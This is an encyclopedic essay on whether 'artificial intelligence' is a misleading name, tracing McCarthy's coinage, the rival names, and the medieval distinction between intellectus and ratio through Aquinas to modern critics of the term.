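# Whether "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name: the meaning of intelligence in the debate

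## Where the name came from and what "intelligence" can mean

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is the name of a branch of computer science that took shape in the United States in the mid-1950s, and of the programs it produces. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term in 1955 for a grant application. Objections began almost at once and have continued ever since. Some critics hold that the machines only calculate, so calling them intelligent credits them with something they lack. Defenders answer that a machine which does what intelligent people do deserves the word, and many people think the dispute is only about a label. Whether the name is wrong depends on what "intelligence" means, which is hard to settle. If it is wrong, whether that matters depends on what people do because of it.

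Critics often object to the term "artificial intelligence" as a whole. An essay on the philosophy site IAI quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who finds it misleading and "maybe even a little dangerous". Willison (2023) repeats a joke in which one person asks what artificial intelligence is and another answers, "A poor choice of words in 1954" (the term dates from 1955). Neither remark makes clear whether the problem is "artificial" or "intelligence", and the difference matters.

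One complaint about the name is that the machines are not intelligent. Another concerns "artificial", which can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial leather. People who hear the second sense will take the name to mean fake intelligence. President Trump did so in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "the use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake," as quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. He has since ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. The scholar Kate Crawford also objects to "artificial", but because she thinks the technology is not artificial at all, since it consists of natural resources, fuel and human labour. She also denies that it is intelligent, Sanguinetti reports in *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*.

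Another complaint is that one name covers unlike things. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists programs for predicting the shape of a protein, for transcribing speech and for choosing moves in Go, and denies that they form a coherent set of technologies. Her point would stand even if one of those programs turned out to understand what it was doing. Trump's objection to "artificial" takes "intelligence" for granted. An argument for one of these complaints therefore rarely supports another, though writers on the subject often switch between them.

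### How McCarthy chose the words

McCarthy spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Laboratories, where he worked with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the two agreed to edit a volume of papers. McCarthy hoped for contributions about intelligent machines. But Shannon thought any term other than "automata" too flashy for the title, according to a passage by the historian Pamela McCorduck that Artzi (2025) reprints in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. In mathematics, an automaton is an abstract machine that passes from one state to another according to fixed rules. The book appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*, and most of the contributors had written about automata. Only one or two of the papers had anything to do with machine intelligence, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024). McCarthy was disappointed, but he admitted in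 the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that he "really didn't have any right to complain", because the volume included a paper by the logician Stephen Kleene that became famous.

By 1955 McCarthy was an assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and was planning a summer of joint work on the subject he had wanted the book to be about. He, Shannon, Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave them $7,500, about half of what they had asked for. Their application, dated 31 August 1955, contains the earliest use of "artificial intelligence" that the *Oxford English Dictionary* records, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. McCarthy had a vague feeling that he had met the phrase somewhere before, but he never found where.

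McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, rested the plan on a conjecture: that people could, at least in principle, describe every feature of intelligence, learning included, so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". They did not define intelligence. They named things that people do and machines at the time could not, such as using language, forming concepts and solving problems "now reserved for humans", and they set out seven topics for the summer:

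- automatic computers, where they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than any lack of speed or memory
- how to program a computer to use a language
- "neuron nets", that is, how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts
- a theory of how much calculation a problem requires
- self-improvement by machines
- abstraction from sensory and other data
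- randomness and its part in creativity

"Simulate" is a careful verb, because one can accept that a machine might simulate every feature of intelligence and still deny that the machine has any. McCarthy did not keep to that wording. When his colleague Nils Nilsson described the aim in the 2007 interview as using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy corrected him, saying the aim was "making computers be intelligent".

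McCarthy explained the choice of name several times, and his explanations differ. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wrote that many papers in the automata volume had struck him as pedestrian, so when he had to name the summer study he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", meaning to declare its cause too openly to back out. In his review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener at MIT. Cyberneticians concentrated on feedback, as in a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and corrects it. McCarthy thought their emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to choose between accepting Wiener "as a guru" and arguing with him. In 2007 he was more offhand: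 "I had to call it something."

None of those three accounts gives money as the reason for the name. Sanguinetti writes, however, that McCarthy said on several occasions that he had wanted a catchy label to attract funds and well-known experts, and Bender calls the name a marketing term from its first use. The motive is plausible, since the phrase first appeared in a request for money, and McCarthy could have wanted a grant, a clear name for the work and some distance from Wiener all at once. He was looking back thirty years or more each time, and in 1987 he warned readers that he had not interviewed anyone or checked any documents, so ranking the reasons is probably unwise.

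In 1955 the name had very little to describe. McCarthy recalled that only two parties at Dartmouth the next summer had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems, and Arthur Samuel had a program that learned to play checkers. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky "had theories." He thought researchers accepted the name because they came to see the value of stating the field's long-term goal in its title. A name for a goal cannot misdescribe existing machines the way a name for a product can. Much of the later trouble comes from people applying the goal's name to whatever the field has produced so far.

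### The names that lost

The Dartmouth participants did not settle on a name. The historian Margaret Boden, whom Artzi also quotes, lists five that they argued over: cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing, machine intelligence and artificial intelligence.

Newell and Simon chose the name "complex information processing" and kept using it for some years. They may have preferred it because they studied human thinking as well as programming computers, and the phrase applies equally to a person solving a puzzle and to a program solving one. McCarthy, by contrast, said that he had no interest in human behaviour except as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. He later remarked that the organizations that held out longest against his name did not contribute much to the subject. He almost certainly didn't mean Newell, because in the same account he calls Newell the first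 person to deserve the title of computer-based AI professional.

The term "machine intelligence" was more common in Britain. Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, and Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war and later led research at Edinburgh, edited a long series of volumes titled *Machine Intelligence*. In *Where the name artificial intelligence came from*, an article for The Conversation, Ambuj Tewari of the University of Michigan insists that cybernetics, machine intelligence, artificial intelligence and superintelligence (a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly every field) are different things. The distinction is useful to readers today, but when Michie, McCarthy and eight others met on Lake Como in 1972 to discuss the dangers of such machines, they used "machine intelligence" and "AI"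 interchangeably.

Samuel disliked McCarthy's phrase because he thought "artificial" suggested that there was something phony about the work. Sanguinetti mentions "phony" and "too flashy" among the early criticisms, along with the question of why anyone should pursue artificial intelligence when they could pursue the real kind. Samuel's complaint and this question both take "artificial" to mean fake, as in "artificial leather", the same sense Trump used in his speech seventy years later.

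Each rejected name would have answered some complaints but not others. "Machine intelligence" avoids suggesting that the intelligence is fake, but it keeps the disputed word. "Complex information processing" drops both "artificial" and "intelligence", so nobody could accuse its users of crediting a computer with a mind. But it would have grouped unlike things together even more than "artificial intelligence" does, since a large payroll system also processes complex information.

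### What the name covers now

McCarthy's boundary with cybernetics did not last. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who points out that McCarthy's programme relied on logic while Wiener's drew on statistics, pattern recognition and control theory. Jordan adds that Wiener's agenda now prevails under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". The systems most people mean by "AI" today are statistical.

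They are examples of machine learning, in which programmers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs match a set of examples, instead of writing the rules for the task themselves. The New Real's *What Do We Mean By 'Artificial Intelligence'?* compares such a program to a tangle of tubes and valves for mixing paint. Someone with a million lists of ingredients and the colours they produce keeps adjusting the valves until the right colour comes out. A large language model is a program of this type for text. It takes in text divided into short fragments and computes, for every fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In training, the procedure compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually came next in an existing text, adjusts the parameters slightly so that this fragment would have received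 a higher probability, and repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, according to *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024). To produce text, the computer selects one fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks whose results a computer can check, until it answers questions and follows instructions.

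A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website keeps failing. The model produces a command to open the site's error log, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the log's contents to the text. The model then runs on the extended text and produces a change to the site's code, followed by a command to test the change. This repeats until the model produces a final report or the surrounding program reaches a limit on time or cost. The agent's tools may include a web browser, a code runner or a company's own software. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes agents as systems that take actions on someone's behalf, use software and carry out multi-step tasks. The same model can run as both a chatbot and an agent.

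### Four senses of "intelligence"

Call a language model intelligent, and a listener can take the word in at least four ways.

The easiest sense to set aside is gathered information, as in "intelligence agency". A naval officer who has intelligence of an enemy fleet knows where its ships are, but need not be clever. Hardly anyone in the dispute means this, although it is an oddly good description of a program built from a huge collection of other people's writing.

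Psychologists use "intelligence" for a trait that they can measure and on which they can rank people. When they report that one child is more intelligent than another, they mean that the first did better on a set of tests. This usage draws on two pieces of work. In France, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a series of graded tasks in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. In Britain, Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. In his model, a person's score on any test is their *g*, weighted by how heavily the test draws on it, plus an ability specific to that test. Bender rejects this whole tradition and regards human intelligence as an ill-defined concept with roots in race science and in the belief that one number can represent a person's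 abilities.

Even someone who accepts *g* for people should be cautious about extending it to machines. Spearman inferred the factor from correlations between pupils' results on different tests, and those correlations are why a psychologist can expect a child who does well at arithmetic to do fairly well at reading. A chess program that beats the world champion may be unable to do anything else. If machines' results on different tests are not correlated as people's are, a machine's score on one human test is weak evidence of its other abilities.

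McCarthy used "intelligence" to mean success at reaching goals or doing tasks. In this sense, a chess program that wins its games is intelligent at chess, however it arrives at its moves. He told Nilsson in 2007 that "we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things", and that it made no difference whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. This is a performance definition, one that counts a system as intelligent for what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. McCarthy sometimes spoke as if he was interested in more than performance. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), prepared for a debate with the British mathematician James Lighthill, a severe critic of the field, defined artificial intelligence as the study of "intellectual mechanisms" apart from how humans or animals realize them. "Mechanisms" refers to how a result comes about, and a researcher can care a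 great deal about that while still calling a system intelligent on results alone.

The oldest sense of "intelligence" is understanding. The word comes from the Latin *intellegere*, to discern or understand. Medieval philosophers reserved the related noun *intellectus* for a direct grasp of what a thing is or that a principle is true, and used *ratio* for step-by-step reasoning. To understand something in this sense is to grasp what it means or why it is true, which is different from producing the right result. A pupil who has memorized the rule that a minus times a minus is a plus can multiply negative numbers correctly without knowing why the rule holds.

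Most of the serious disagreement over the name is between people who use this sense and people who use McCarthy's. His review of the Bloomfield collection shows how the two sides can fail to address each other's point. The philosopher S. G. Shanker, one of the contributors, had called the idea of artificial intelligence a "category error". McCarthy searched the chapter for any activity in which, on Shanker's view, "the external performance of computer programs must remain inferior" to that of humans. He found none, and concluded that much of the argument amounted to a demand that no explanation relate different levels of organization, such as nerve cells and reaction times. That is a fair way to test an objection if intelligence is judged by performance. It would not persuade a critic who means understanding, because such a critic can grant the performance and still ask whether the machine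 understands anything.

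## Intellectus and ratio in medieval philosophy

Medieval philosophers examined *intellectus* (understanding) by comparing it with *ratio* (step-by-step reasoning). Seeing that a whole is greater than its part takes *intellectus*, while working out the area of a field takes *ratio*. Most knowledge requires both. They disagreed about how the two are related, particularly whether the soul has a separate power for each or a single power that does both.

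### The Greek source

*Intellectus* and *ratio* descend, with some changes, from the Greek *nous* and *dianoia*. Plato explained the contrast in the *Republic* with an example from geometry. Geometers assume certain things, such as odd and even numbers and the kinds of angle, and argue from them to a conclusion. Plato called this *dianoia*, or thinking. He ranked it below the knowledge of someone who has gone beyond the assumptions to a principle that depends on none, and he connected that higher knowledge with *nous*.

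Aristotle came to the distinction through a problem about proof. A proof gives knowledge of its conclusion only to someone who already knows its premises. If every premise had to be proved, the proofs would never end. Aristotle therefore held in *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific proof, that science rests on first premises that people know without proving them. In the last chapter, he asked how people come to know them.

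Aristotle argued that people cannot have this knowledge from birth, because it would be strange to possess something more accurate than proof without noticing. They also cannot acquire it from nothing, since all learning starts from something already known. He proposed that this knowledge develops from sense perception, a capacity that falls short of knowledge and that every animal has from birth. In some animals the impression remains after the perceiving ends, and this is memory. Many memories of the same thing make up an experience, and from experience a person arrives at a universal, a notion that applies to many individuals. Aristotle compared this to an army in flight, where one soldier stops and makes a stand, then another, until the line has formed again. Someone who sees Callias already perceives a man, and can go on from several species to the notion of an animal.

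Aristotle called this route induction. He also used elimination to identify the state of mind that grasps the principles. He ruled out opinion and calculation because they can be wrong. Scientific knowledge is always true, but it consists of reasoning from the principles, so it cannot supply them. This left nous, the only other state that is always true.

An argument by elimination shows that something must account for our grasp of the principles, but not how it does so, and scholars still disagree about what nous is. Biondi, who translated the chapter and wrote a commentary on it, defends the traditional reading that the mind's grasp of the principles rests on human intuition. Jonathan Barnes, in his own commentary, took nous to be the state of someone who has already grasped the principles through induction. Bronstein (2012) argues that the chapter answers much less of the question than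 commentators usually think. If Barnes is right, Aristotle did not mean a special faculty of insight, and later authors who described one were adding to his account.

Translation makes this harder to sort out. G. R. G. Mure translates *nous* as "intuition", while E. S. Bouchier, in his version of the chapter, *On the attainment of Primary Principles*, uses "Pure Reason". The Latin terms did not match the Greek ones neatly either. In the first sentence of the treatise, Aristotle describes a kind of learning with an adjective formed from *dianoia*. The Latin would be expected to use a word related to *ratio*, but it has *intellectiva*.

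### Boethius's four ways of knowing

Boethius, a Roman statesman who translated some of Aristotle's logic into Latin, wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in about 524, in prison and awaiting execution. Medieval readers quoted its comparison of reasoning and understanding for centuries. In the fourth book Philosophy, who appears to him as a woman, says that reasoning is to understanding as time is to eternity and as the circumference of a circle is to its centre. A person who reasons takes in one thing after another, like a traveller going round the circumference, whereas understanding takes in everything at once. She uses the comparison to explain how God's single, unchanging plan relates to the events that carry it out over time.

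In the fifth book Boethius ranks four ways of knowing. He holds that what someone can know of a thing depends on the nature of the knower. Sight takes in a whole ball from a distance, while touch has to travel over its surface. In the case of a man, one perceives his shape in matter through the senses, and the shape without the matter through imagination. One uses reason to consider the kind he belongs to, and can define man as a two-footed, reasoning animal. Intelligence (*intelligentia*) would let one see the form itself in its simplicity, beyond the general kind. Each way of knowing includes what the lower ones provide, but gives no access to what is known only through the higher ones.

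Boethius then assigns these ways of knowing to different beings. Shellfish that cling to rocks have only sense, and animals that move about have imagination as well. Reason belongs to the human race alone, and intelligence to God alone. (The translation from Standard Ebooks has "Thought" for this human reason, another sign of how unsettled the English terms are.)

Boethius ranked sense, imagination, reason and intelligence to answer an objection about free will. The objection is that God cannot know in advance what people will freely choose, because nobody can be certain of something that might turn out otherwise. Boethius imagines sense and imagination objecting to reason in a similar way, claiming that universals do not exist because everything they perceive is an individual. He expects the reader to side with reason, and argues that human beings likewise should not suppose that God's intelligence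 has the limits of their reason. Whether or not this rescues free will, it left later philosophers to explain how human beings could grasp any of Aristotle's first premises if intelligence is God's alone and humans only reason.

### Isaac of Stella and Gundissalinus

In the twelfth century several authors split Boethius's top level in two, which gave them intellectus and intelligentia above ratio. One was Isaac of Stella, abbot of a Cistercian monastery near Poitiers, who wrote a letter about the soul to a monk named Alcher. The abbey of Timadeuc has put it into French as *Traité De anima* (2020). Isaac describes five steps by which the soul climbs towards wisdom, and he compares each with a layer of the physical world:

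- by sense, which is like earth, the soul perceives bodies that are present
- by imagination, like water, it perceives the likenesses of bodies that are absent
- by reason, like air, it perceives the forms of bodies, such as their natures and dimensions, which are not bodies themselves but cannot exist without them
- by intellect, like the firmament, it perceives created spirits, which need neither a body nor a place but do exist in time
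- by intelligence, like the fiery heaven above the firmament, it perceives God, so far as its nature allows

Isaac separates intellectus from ratio by what the soul perceives, whereas Aristotle separated nous from scientific knowledge by whether a person knows through argument. For Isaac, mathematics belongs to ratio because of its subject matter, so even a flash of mathematical insight would count as ratio.

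Isaac believed in separate powers up to a point. He defines each step as a force of the soul, and the dictionary entry *intelligence* translates his word as "faculty". But he also insists that all five are the soul itself. They differ in their activities but share one essence, so they are not parts that could be assembled into a soul. Whether he distinguishes faculties or acts therefore depends on how much independence something needs to count as a faculty.

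Dominicus Gundissalinus, who translated Arabic philosophy into Latin at Toledo, gave the highest level a more exalted role. According to *intelligence*, he wrote in his own book on the soul that intellectus produces science by separating what the mind can understand from what the senses perceive. Intelligentia produces wisdom and is the "superior eye" with which the soul contemplates itself and sees God and eternal things as if in a mirror. Gundissalinus likened this to rapture, such as the apostle Paul's ascent to the third heaven. Few people could claim such an experience, so his intelligentia is very different from the ordinary grasp of a premise that had concerned Aristotle.

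*De spiritu et anima* ("On the Spirit and the Soul") spread the idea of a ladder of powers much further, because readers believed that Augustine had written it. This twelfth-century compilation reuses many passages from Isaac's letter. Mews (2018) traces the dispute over its authorship in *Debating the Authority of Pseudo-Augustine's De spiritu et anima*. Scholars have proposed Alcher, the theologian Peter Comestor and even Isaac himself, though Mews points to large differences from Isaac, including the compiler's preoccupation with sin. Franciscans revered the book. The Dominican Albert the Great attributed it to a Cistercian called William "who said many false things", and his pupil Thomas Aquinas wrote that nobody need worry much about its contents.

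### Aquinas's answer

Aquinas asked twice whether reason and intellect are distinct powers, first in *De veritate* ("On Truth"), in the question titled *Higher and Lower Reason*, and about ten years later in the *Summa Theologiae*, in the question titled *The intellectual powers* in New Advent's English version. In the *Summa*, he first gives three objections to his own view that they are one power. The first is that *De spiritu et anima* lists reason and intellect as successive steps, like sense and imagination, which are certainly different powers. The second is that Boethius compares intellect to eternity and reason to time, and one power could hardly belong to both. The third is that human beings share intellect with the angels, while reason is peculiar to human beings.

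Aquinas replies that to understand is "simply to apprehend intelligible truth", while to reason is to advance from one thing understood to another in order to know such a truth. Reasoning is thus related to understanding as movement is to rest, or as acquiring something is to having it. In the physics he accepted, the same nature makes a stone fall and keeps it on the ground once it has landed, so moving and resting do not require two powers. He concludes that a person likewise reasons towards a truth and understands it by the same power.

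*De veritate* supplies a rule behind this step, which Aquinas takes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna: different acts point to different powers only when they cannot be traced to a common principle. Receiving an impression and keeping it have no common principle, since wet things take an impression easily and dry things hold it. Sense, which receives the forms of bodies, and imagination, which retains them, must therefore be different powers. Moving towards a place and resting there do have a common principle. The argument depends on comparing reasoning to moving and understanding to resting. Someone who thought that reasoning and understanding were more like receiving and retaining could accept Avicenna's rule and still count two powers.

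Aquinas explains separately why reasoning begins in understanding and why it ends there. It begins there because the mind needs a starting point to move from one thing to another, and it starts from principles that it simply sees to be true. This is Aristotle's argument about premises, put in terms of motion. Reasoning returns to understanding because reaching a conclusion does not make anyone certain of it. To judge a conclusion, a person breaks it down and traces it back to first principles. In *Higher and Lower Reason*, Aquinas calls understanding the source of reasoning in discovery and its term, or end point, in judgment.

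Aquinas holds that angels do not reason, because they receive their knowledge of truth all at once and have nothing to work out. He compares them to the sun and stars, which he believed had been complete from the beginning, whereas plants and animals reach their full state by growing. Human beings reason because their knowledge is imperfect. This is why he calls angels "intellectual" and human souls "rational", and he means "rational" as the humbler description.

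Human beings nevertheless have a small share in the angels' kind of knowledge. They grasp first principles without argument, through what Aquinas calls the "understanding of principles", which is a natural habit, or settled disposition, and not an additional power. He compares this small share with the prudence of animals, which act sensibly in some matters without possessing reason. He also explains the Latin verb *intelligere* by saying that a person who understands reads (*legit*) the truth within (*intus*) the essence of a thing. Modern etymologists generally derive the prefix from *inter*, "between", but his derivation shows what he took understanding to be.

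Aquinas still had to explain intelligentia, the highest power on Isaac's and Gundissalinus's lists. In a later article of the same question, in New Advent's translation, he answers that the word properly names the intellect's act of understanding, so intelligence differs from intellect as an act differs from the power that performs it. He adds that some books translated from Arabic call the angels "intelligences", perhaps because they are always actually understanding. Boethius had reserved intelligence for God, and Aquinas takes him to mean understanding everything without investigation. He reads the list in *De spiritu et anima* as the order of the soul's acts, and adds that "that book is not of great authority".

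Aquinas therefore holds that understanding and reason in humans are one power with two acts. He makes an exception for a second use of the word "reason". Some philosophers also used it for an ability to compare individual things, which they located in the middle chamber of the brain. Aquinas agrees that this ability is a different power from understanding, because it belongs to the senses.

### Seventeen times twenty-four

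Multiplying 17 by 24 involves both intellectus and ratio. A person can split 24 into 20 and 4, then multiply each by 17 to get 340 and 68. Adding 60 to 340 gives 400, and adding the remaining 8 gives 408. Each step is an act of ratio because it takes her from something she knows to something she did not know a moment before.

A pupil can learn this procedure by heart and get 408 every time without knowing why she may split the 24. To see why, she can lay out coins in 17 rows of 24 and draw a line down through the rows after the twentieth coin in each. This leaves 17 rows of 20 on the left and 17 rows of 4 on the right, with no coins added or removed. She exercises intellectus when she sees that the two partial results must add up to the whole because regrouping objects cannot change how many there are.

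If she counted the coins before and after drawing the line, she would learn only that the number stayed the same this time. She now sees that it could not have changed, for coins or for anything else that stays put while someone sorts it. She probably was not born knowing this, since the psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children often think a row of counters has more in it after someone spreads the counters out. That fits Aristotle's account, in which people come to a principle through many particular cases but do not prove it from them. In a similar example, Isaac told Alcher to set out four stones and then three, and to take the three away again. Four and three still make seven, and Isaac thought that the soul might outlast the body as a number outlasts the things counted.

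Suppose the pupil is tired and writes 398 by mistake. She cannot find the error by looking at the answer. In a small-scale version of Aquinas's return to principles, she has to go back through the steps until she finds the faulty one, and she can stop when every step rests on something she sees to be true.

The example is imperfect because the rule that allows her to split the 24 is not strictly a first principle. Mathematicians can prove it from the axioms for arithmetic that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889. That leaves the question of how people know the axioms, which Peano's system assumes without proof. A follower of Aquinas would answer that people see that the axioms are true. Others would say that people merely agree to use them, and Thomas Hobbes had already taken a similar view of reasoning in general.

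### Hobbes, Kant and Pieper

In the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He applied this well beyond numbers, saying that logicians add two names to make a statement and two statements to make an argument, and that lawyers add laws and facts to find what is right or wrong in a private person's actions. He noted that the Romans called their accounts of money *rationes*, and he thought the word for reason came from bookkeeping.

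Aquinas could have accepted much of this as a description of ratio, but Hobbes differs from him over where reasoning starts. For Hobbes, it starts from definitions, because people reckon with names whose meanings they have agreed, and understanding is only the conception that speech produces in a hearer. His account includes no direct grasp of how things are. The difference also affects how people settle disagreements. On Aquinas's view, they would trace their conclusions back to principles that both sides can see. Hobbes observed that even the ablest people make mistakes in reckoning, and that when two of them disagree they must choose a judge and abide by his decision.

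Immanuel Kant kept the older terms but changed their meanings. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he used *Verstand*, the usual German equivalent of intellectus, for the ability to think by means of concepts, and he described human understanding as discursive, which had been the distinguishing feature of ratio. He called direct acquaintance with an object intuition, and he held that human beings have it only through the senses. An understanding that could know its objects directly, without the senses, would be something like God's. Kant was thus closer to Boethius, who had reserved intelligence for God, than to Aquinas, who gave human beings a share in it. The word "understanding" can therefore mislead English readers, because in a translation of Aquinas it means the direct grasp that Kant denied to the human understanding.

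The German philosopher Josef Pieper revived the medieval distinction in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (published in German in 1948). He objected to Kant's view that all human knowledge is discursive, because it would mean that all knowledge is work. Pieper agreed that ratio, the power of searching, comparing and drawing conclusions, takes effort. But he described intellectus as a kind of looking, in which a truth comes to the mind as a landscape comes to the eye, and he held that ordinary human knowing includes both. He wanted to defend leisure against a culture that values only what people have laboured for. Mars Hill Audio (2024) quotes the book to introduce an interview on whether the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people.

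Mars Hill Audio quotes a description of the medieval distinction between "the understanding as ratio and the understanding as intellectus". This careful wording fits Aquinas's view that the two are a single power. However, Pieper's contrast between working and looking makes it easy to imagine two separate faculties, as readers of *De spiritu et anima* did. If they are separate, a being could in principle have all of ratio and no intellectus. That is much harder to conceive on Aquinas's account, in which reasoning needs understanding both to begin and to check its results.

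## The view that the name mistakes calculation for understanding

Several present-day philosophers and theologians turn the medieval distinction against the name "artificial intelligence". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the act of understanding, of grasping what something means or why it is true.
2. A computer only carries out steps.
3. Carrying out steps, however many and however quickly, does not amount to understanding.
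4. So anyone who calls a computer intelligent credits it with an understanding that it lacks.

Critics of the name often leave out the premise their opponents dispute, which is that carrying out steps, however many, is not enough for understanding. Everybody agrees that computers carry out steps. Someone who thinks the name is accurate can add that understanding consists of carrying out enough of the right ones.

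Critics of the name can admit that the machines are powerful. The philosopher D. C. Schindler did so in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a discussion with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the artist Jonathan Pageau. He said that he would not want to "concede the word intelligence for just mind power". He did not define "mind power", but it can mean the ability to produce the results that thinking produces, with or without understanding them. A pocket calculator has a little mind power because it gives 408 for 17 times 24, whether or not it understands why. In these terms, the critics object that the name implies that a machine with mind power also understands.

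### What the critics think is missing

Schindler objects that people who ask whether a machine is intelligent usually test whether it behaves intelligently. He thinks intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting, and he wonders whether anything can be intelligent without first being alive. The parts of a living thing belong together from the start, and parents pass that unity on to their offspring. A manufacturer assembles separate parts, and Schindler doubts that this can produce the kind of unity intelligence requires. Vervaeke also doubts that there can be artificial intelligence without artificial life. But he points out that researchers are already trying to make artificial life, so he thinks the connection with life leaves people with a decision about what to build.

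The Catholic Church makes a similar argument. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two of its departments, begins with the Dartmouth proposal, which described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The note calls this a functional view, because it judges a system by whether its responses are appropriate, regardless of how the system produces them. It concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". It cites Pope Francis's remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead people when used for these systems, and suggests seeing AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The note still uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

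The Vatican's concern is partly moral. If people equate intelligence with performing tasks, they may start to value one another for the work they can do, and the note gives an unconscious person and an unborn child as examples of people who would then be valued less. Schindler, drawing on the philosopher Robert Spaemann, has a related worry that once people define a thing by what it achieves, they can replace it with anything else that achieves the same. These are reasons to be careful about defining intelligence by performance, but they are not evidence that machines fail to understand, since a society could value people for the wrong reasons whether or not its computers understood anything.

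In June 2025, a month after succeeding Francis, Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in a message to a conference on AI in Rome. He warned against confusing access to data, however extensive, with intelligence. He quoted the note's description of intelligence as involving openness to life's ultimate questions and an orientation towards the true and the good. Intelligence in this sense involves much more than grasping why something is true. A mathematician with no interest in ultimate questions still understands mathematics, so a machine could fall short of Leo's standard and still understand a good deal.

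*Artificial Intelligence? I think not!* (2024), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, takes intellectus to be an intuitive grasp of meaningful relations in the world, which depends on having a body and a language. The essayist argues that algorithms have no understanding because they have no body and no world, and that calling a program intelligent is a "category mistake" that more computing power cannot correct. The essayist would like the industry to go back to "complex information processing", the name Newell and Simon preferred.

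The appeal to the body creates a difficulty for anyone who also relies on Aquinas, because his angels have no bodies and understand better than people do. A writer in Public Discourse (2024), who was teaching a university seminar on angels and demons, worried that his scepticism about AI might be a prejudice in favour of creatures like himself. He used angels to check, since a theory of intelligence that covers them cannot depend on flesh and blood. The lack of a body therefore cannot show by itself that computers lack understanding. It could show only that they do not acquire understanding through the senses, as human beings do.

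The essayist bases his argument on Aquinas's account of understanding rather than on the body. On this account, people think about individual horses, such as Bucephalus and Secretariat, and when they understand, they grasp what it is to be a horse. The essayist also holds that a mind must have a will, because a thinker directs its own attention and sets its own goals. In his view, a language model does not try to grasp the world and has no purposes of its own. Its output is no more its own speech than an echo in a cave is the speech of the rocks, because it recombines what people have written about the world.

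### Whether a machine can at least reason

The critics disagree about how much of the name is wrong. Bruno Bérard, in *Unmasking "AI"*, would replace only the word "intelligence". He describes reason as the faculty that calculates and intelligence as the faculty that understands the calculation. He argues that recognizing faces, winning strategy games and driving cars are all calculation and automated reasoning, so the correct name is "artificial reason". He thinks the word "intelligence" misleads people into claiming that programs understand speech rather than recognize it, or interpret data rather than organize it, and into expecting programs to have consciousness, a will and feelings.

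Bérard's idea of "mental energy" is similar to "mind-power". In his account, people added steam, oil and atomic energy to the power of their muscles, and since 7 August 1944, when IBM's Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator entered service, they have been adding to the power of their minds. He thinks this energy may become as destructive as an atomic bomb, so he does not mean his new name to be reassuring.

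Public Discourse's essayist takes the stricter view that a language model is capable "neither of discursive thought nor of understanding", which rules out artificial reason as well. Someone who writes a letter, he argues, chooses her words as she goes, changes direction when she understands more, and decides where to stop. A chatbot can quickly produce a text that resembles a letter, but in his view it has not gone through any such process. The Oxford University Press essay and the Vatican's note also deny that machines think.

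Aquinas's texts support the stricter version, because he held that reasoning both starts from understanding and returns to it. If a machine understands nothing, it can neither begin nor complete this process. Bérard treats reason and intelligence as two faculties, whereas Aquinas considered them a single power. Bérard also quotes Aristotle's remark that it is the man who knows, not his intellect. This would imply that it is also the man who reasons, and that a reasoning faculty on its own, even in a machine, does not.

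Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas considers a hound that follows a stag to a place where three roads meet. The hound sniffs at two roads, finds no scent and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons and compares its behaviour to the movements of clocks and other devices, which are orderly because a craftsman used reason in making them. The comparison fits a chess computer of the 1970s fairly well, because programmers had worked out its rules in advance. It fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote the model's rules and its developers often cannot say how it arrives at a particular answer. A follower of Aquinas could reply that the order comes from the people who wrote the training text, which is roughly what Public Discourse's essayist means by the echo.

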